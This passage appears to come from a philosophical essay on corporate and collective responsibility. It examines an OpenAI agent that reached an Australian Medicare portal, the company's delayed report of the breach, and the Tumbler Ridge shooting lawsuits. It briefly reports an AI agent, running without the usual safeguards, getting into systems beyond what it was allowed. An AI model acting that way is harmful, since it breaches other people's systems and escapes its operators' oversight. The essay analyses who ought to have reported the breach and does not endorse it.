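So the instances had the evidence before either company did, and some of them drew the right conclusion from it. If an instance can have a duty to report, the case for one is stronger here than it was for the drug officer who knew only which factory had made a batch. But the only sign the companies received was in transcripts they had not yet reviewed.

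Anthropic says that many factors contributed and that it is approaching the fixes "as if the responsibility were ours alone". This commits the company to putting things right, but "as if" leaves open who was to blame. The commitment resembles ScienceLab's duty to compensate its patients.

### Four views of the Medicare case

The Medicare case has two periods that raise different questions. Until some point before 12 August, the record existed but nobody at OpenAI is known to have noticed it. From then until 10 September, members of its security team knew about it. The table applies the four positions to each period.

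| Position | While the record was unread | Once the security team knew |
|---|---|---|
| Only members have duties | Whoever was in charge of monitoring should have arranged for someone to look | Those who knew should have told Australia, or pressed colleagues to |
| An organised group has evidence of its own | OpenAI ought to have told Australia if an unread record counts as its evidence | OpenAI had the evidence and ought to have told Australia |
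| Unorganised people can be obligated together | No joint obligation yet, because nobody could identify what to do | OpenAI and the agency ought to fix the flaw together, beginning with a message from OpenAI |
| The facts, or the speaker's information, settle it | OpenAI ought to have told Australia, relative to the facts or to its records | The same |

The positions differ mainly on the unread record. If everything in a company's files counts as its evidence, OpenAI ought to have told Australia on 19 June. That seems too strict when the record was one among billions. If a company must also have a working procedure for retrieving the record, the answer depends on whether OpenAI had one in June. A review found the record in August, but OpenAI started that review because of the attack on Hugging Face. If OpenAI had no such procedure before the review, then on this second view it had no evidence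 of the breach in June, although its role may have required it to monitor agents that could reach other people's computers. Simion and colleagues would count the record as evidence that OpenAI should have had.

An individualist reaches nearly the same result by asking what particular people should have built. No employee could have read billions of runs, and none had a duty to read this one. But someone decided to let an agent without the usual safeguards work on the open internet, and someone decided how closely to monitor it. The individualist can skip the question of what the company knew in June, but she has to find the people who made those decisions, and an Australian official reading the company's emails from outside may be unable to do that.

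The view about unorganised people is more useful for OpenAI and Services Australia, the agency that runs Medicare, taken together, because they had no shared procedure for making decisions. It isn't meant for OpenAI by itself, which has such procedures. In June neither organisation knew where the danger was. In August OpenAI was in the same position as Benny after he had looked through the windows of the burning building. It knew where the danger was, and the agency could close the gap in the portal if OpenAI told it.

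A senator in November might say that OpenAI "ought to have told us in June" while an engineer insists that she did everything she ought to have done. A contextualist can explain this by saying that the two have different information in mind. As with the drug maker, this explanation doesn't settle whether the senator's complaint justifies blame.

There is little need for a theory of scattered evidence in the second period, because the security team had the record and the remaining decision was when to share it. Bot Mutiny's *OpenAI's agent got into a Medicare portal in June* (2026) reports OpenAI's explanation that it wanted to finish its investigation and send a detailed account. Waiting had some merit, because an early report can be wrong. But a short warning would have let the agency look for the flaw, and OpenAI could have corrected the details afterwards. The Straits Times' *OpenAI contrite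 at Australian inquiry on breaches* (2026) reports that Jason Kwon, the company's chief strategy officer, accepted this at a parliamentary hearing on 6 October, saying that OpenAI's response was "not good enough" and that it is better to inform people even with partial information.

How OpenAI shared the information matters as well as when. It sent an email at 2.42 a.m. to a public address for reporting security problems. Services Australia's staff checked that inbox once a day and saw the message about 36 hours later. They confirmed the flaw on 15 September. According to Information Age, the Prime Minister's office and the government's cybersecurity coordinator heard nine days after the email arrived. During those days, the Australian government was itself a group whose senior decision-makers lacked evidence that one of its offices held. Its staff share the responsibility for that part of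 the delay. But a sender who knows a matter is urgent should choose a channel that will reach the right people quickly, and follow up if nobody answers.

### A case in which staff had read the conversations

The lawsuits over a shooting in Canada are an example of a dispute in which the main evidence had already reached the company's staff. On 10 February 2026 Jesse Van Rootselaar killed eight people in Tumbler Ridge, British Columbia, six of them at a secondary school, and then herself. The Canadian Press' *OpenAI challenging B.C. privacy order for details of Tumbler Ridge shooting* (2026) reports that OpenAI had closed her ChatGPT account in June 2025 after it was flagged for concerning behaviour, but didn't tell the police.

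Survivors of a shooting, relatives of victims, the province and the local school district are suing OpenAI and its chief executive, Sam Altman. According to Infobae's *OpenAI pidió un juez que desestime 41 demandas por el tiroteo* (2026), they allege that two employees who reviewed the account thought there was a credible threat and recommended contacting the Canadian authorities. OpenAI says it concluded that the case did not meet its threshold for notifying the police, an imminent and credible risk. In April Altman published a letter in which he regretted that nobody had alerted the police.

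If the allegation is true, the employees had the relevant conversations and shared their conclusion, and somebody decided not to act on it. That would be more like Miller's car maker, where people voiced doubts that changed nothing, than like the three alarms. An individualist could ask who made the decision and why, without settling what OpenAI as a company knew. If the allegation is false, the question is still whether the staff who closed the account judged the risk correctly and whether the company had set the right threshold.

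The threshold for reporting depends partly on how bad each kind of mistake is. If failing to report a real attacker were 99 times as bad as reporting a harmless user, it would be right to report anyone with more than a 1% chance of attacking. A requirement of imminent and credible risk presumably sets a higher threshold. In OpenAI's defence, reporting people with a 1% chance of attacking would give the police the names of 99 harmless people for every attacker, and those 99 would lose their privacy. But someone who had every fact about the account could still disagree with OpenAI about how to weigh these harms, so pooling the facts wouldn't end the dispute.

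Weichel (2026) reports in *OpenAI asks U.S. court to dismiss Tumbler Ridge mass shooting lawsuits* that OpenAI filed dozens of motions in September to have the lawsuits dismissed. In November its lawyers argued that the US Constitution's protection of free speech covers conversations with chatbots and that OpenAI had no duty to alert the police. One plaintiff had invoked a duty to protect third parties, like the one California's Supreme Court recognised for therapists in the Tarasoff case. OpenAI answered that neither it nor ChatGPT is a licensed psychotherapist, and that none of more than 10,000 messages mentioned the school.

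In an order of 3 December 2026, Judge Jacqueline Scott Corley refused most of OpenAI's request to keep the conversations sealed, according to Infobae's *Una jueza de California rechazó ocultar las conversaciones de ChatGPT* (2026). She allowed redactions only for instructions on making weapons and for one name, and required the parties to file the rest of the complaints publicly by 8 December. The order doesn't decide whether OpenAI is liable or whether the allegation about its employees is true. She had scheduled a hearing for 17 December on OpenAI's request to have the case tried in British Columbia.

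One part of the case may involve scattered evidence after all. OpenAI has acknowledged that Van Rootselaar used ChatGPT again through a second account. If its systems didn't connect the two accounts, what staff had learned from the first didn't affect how the company treated the second. Under Diamantis's test, whether OpenAI should have connected them depends on how hard that would have been and how well similar companies recognise people they have banned. A company could also have good privacy reasons not to link accounts too freely. But OpenAI had closed the first account because of violent conversations, which gave it a specific reason to check whether the same person had come back.
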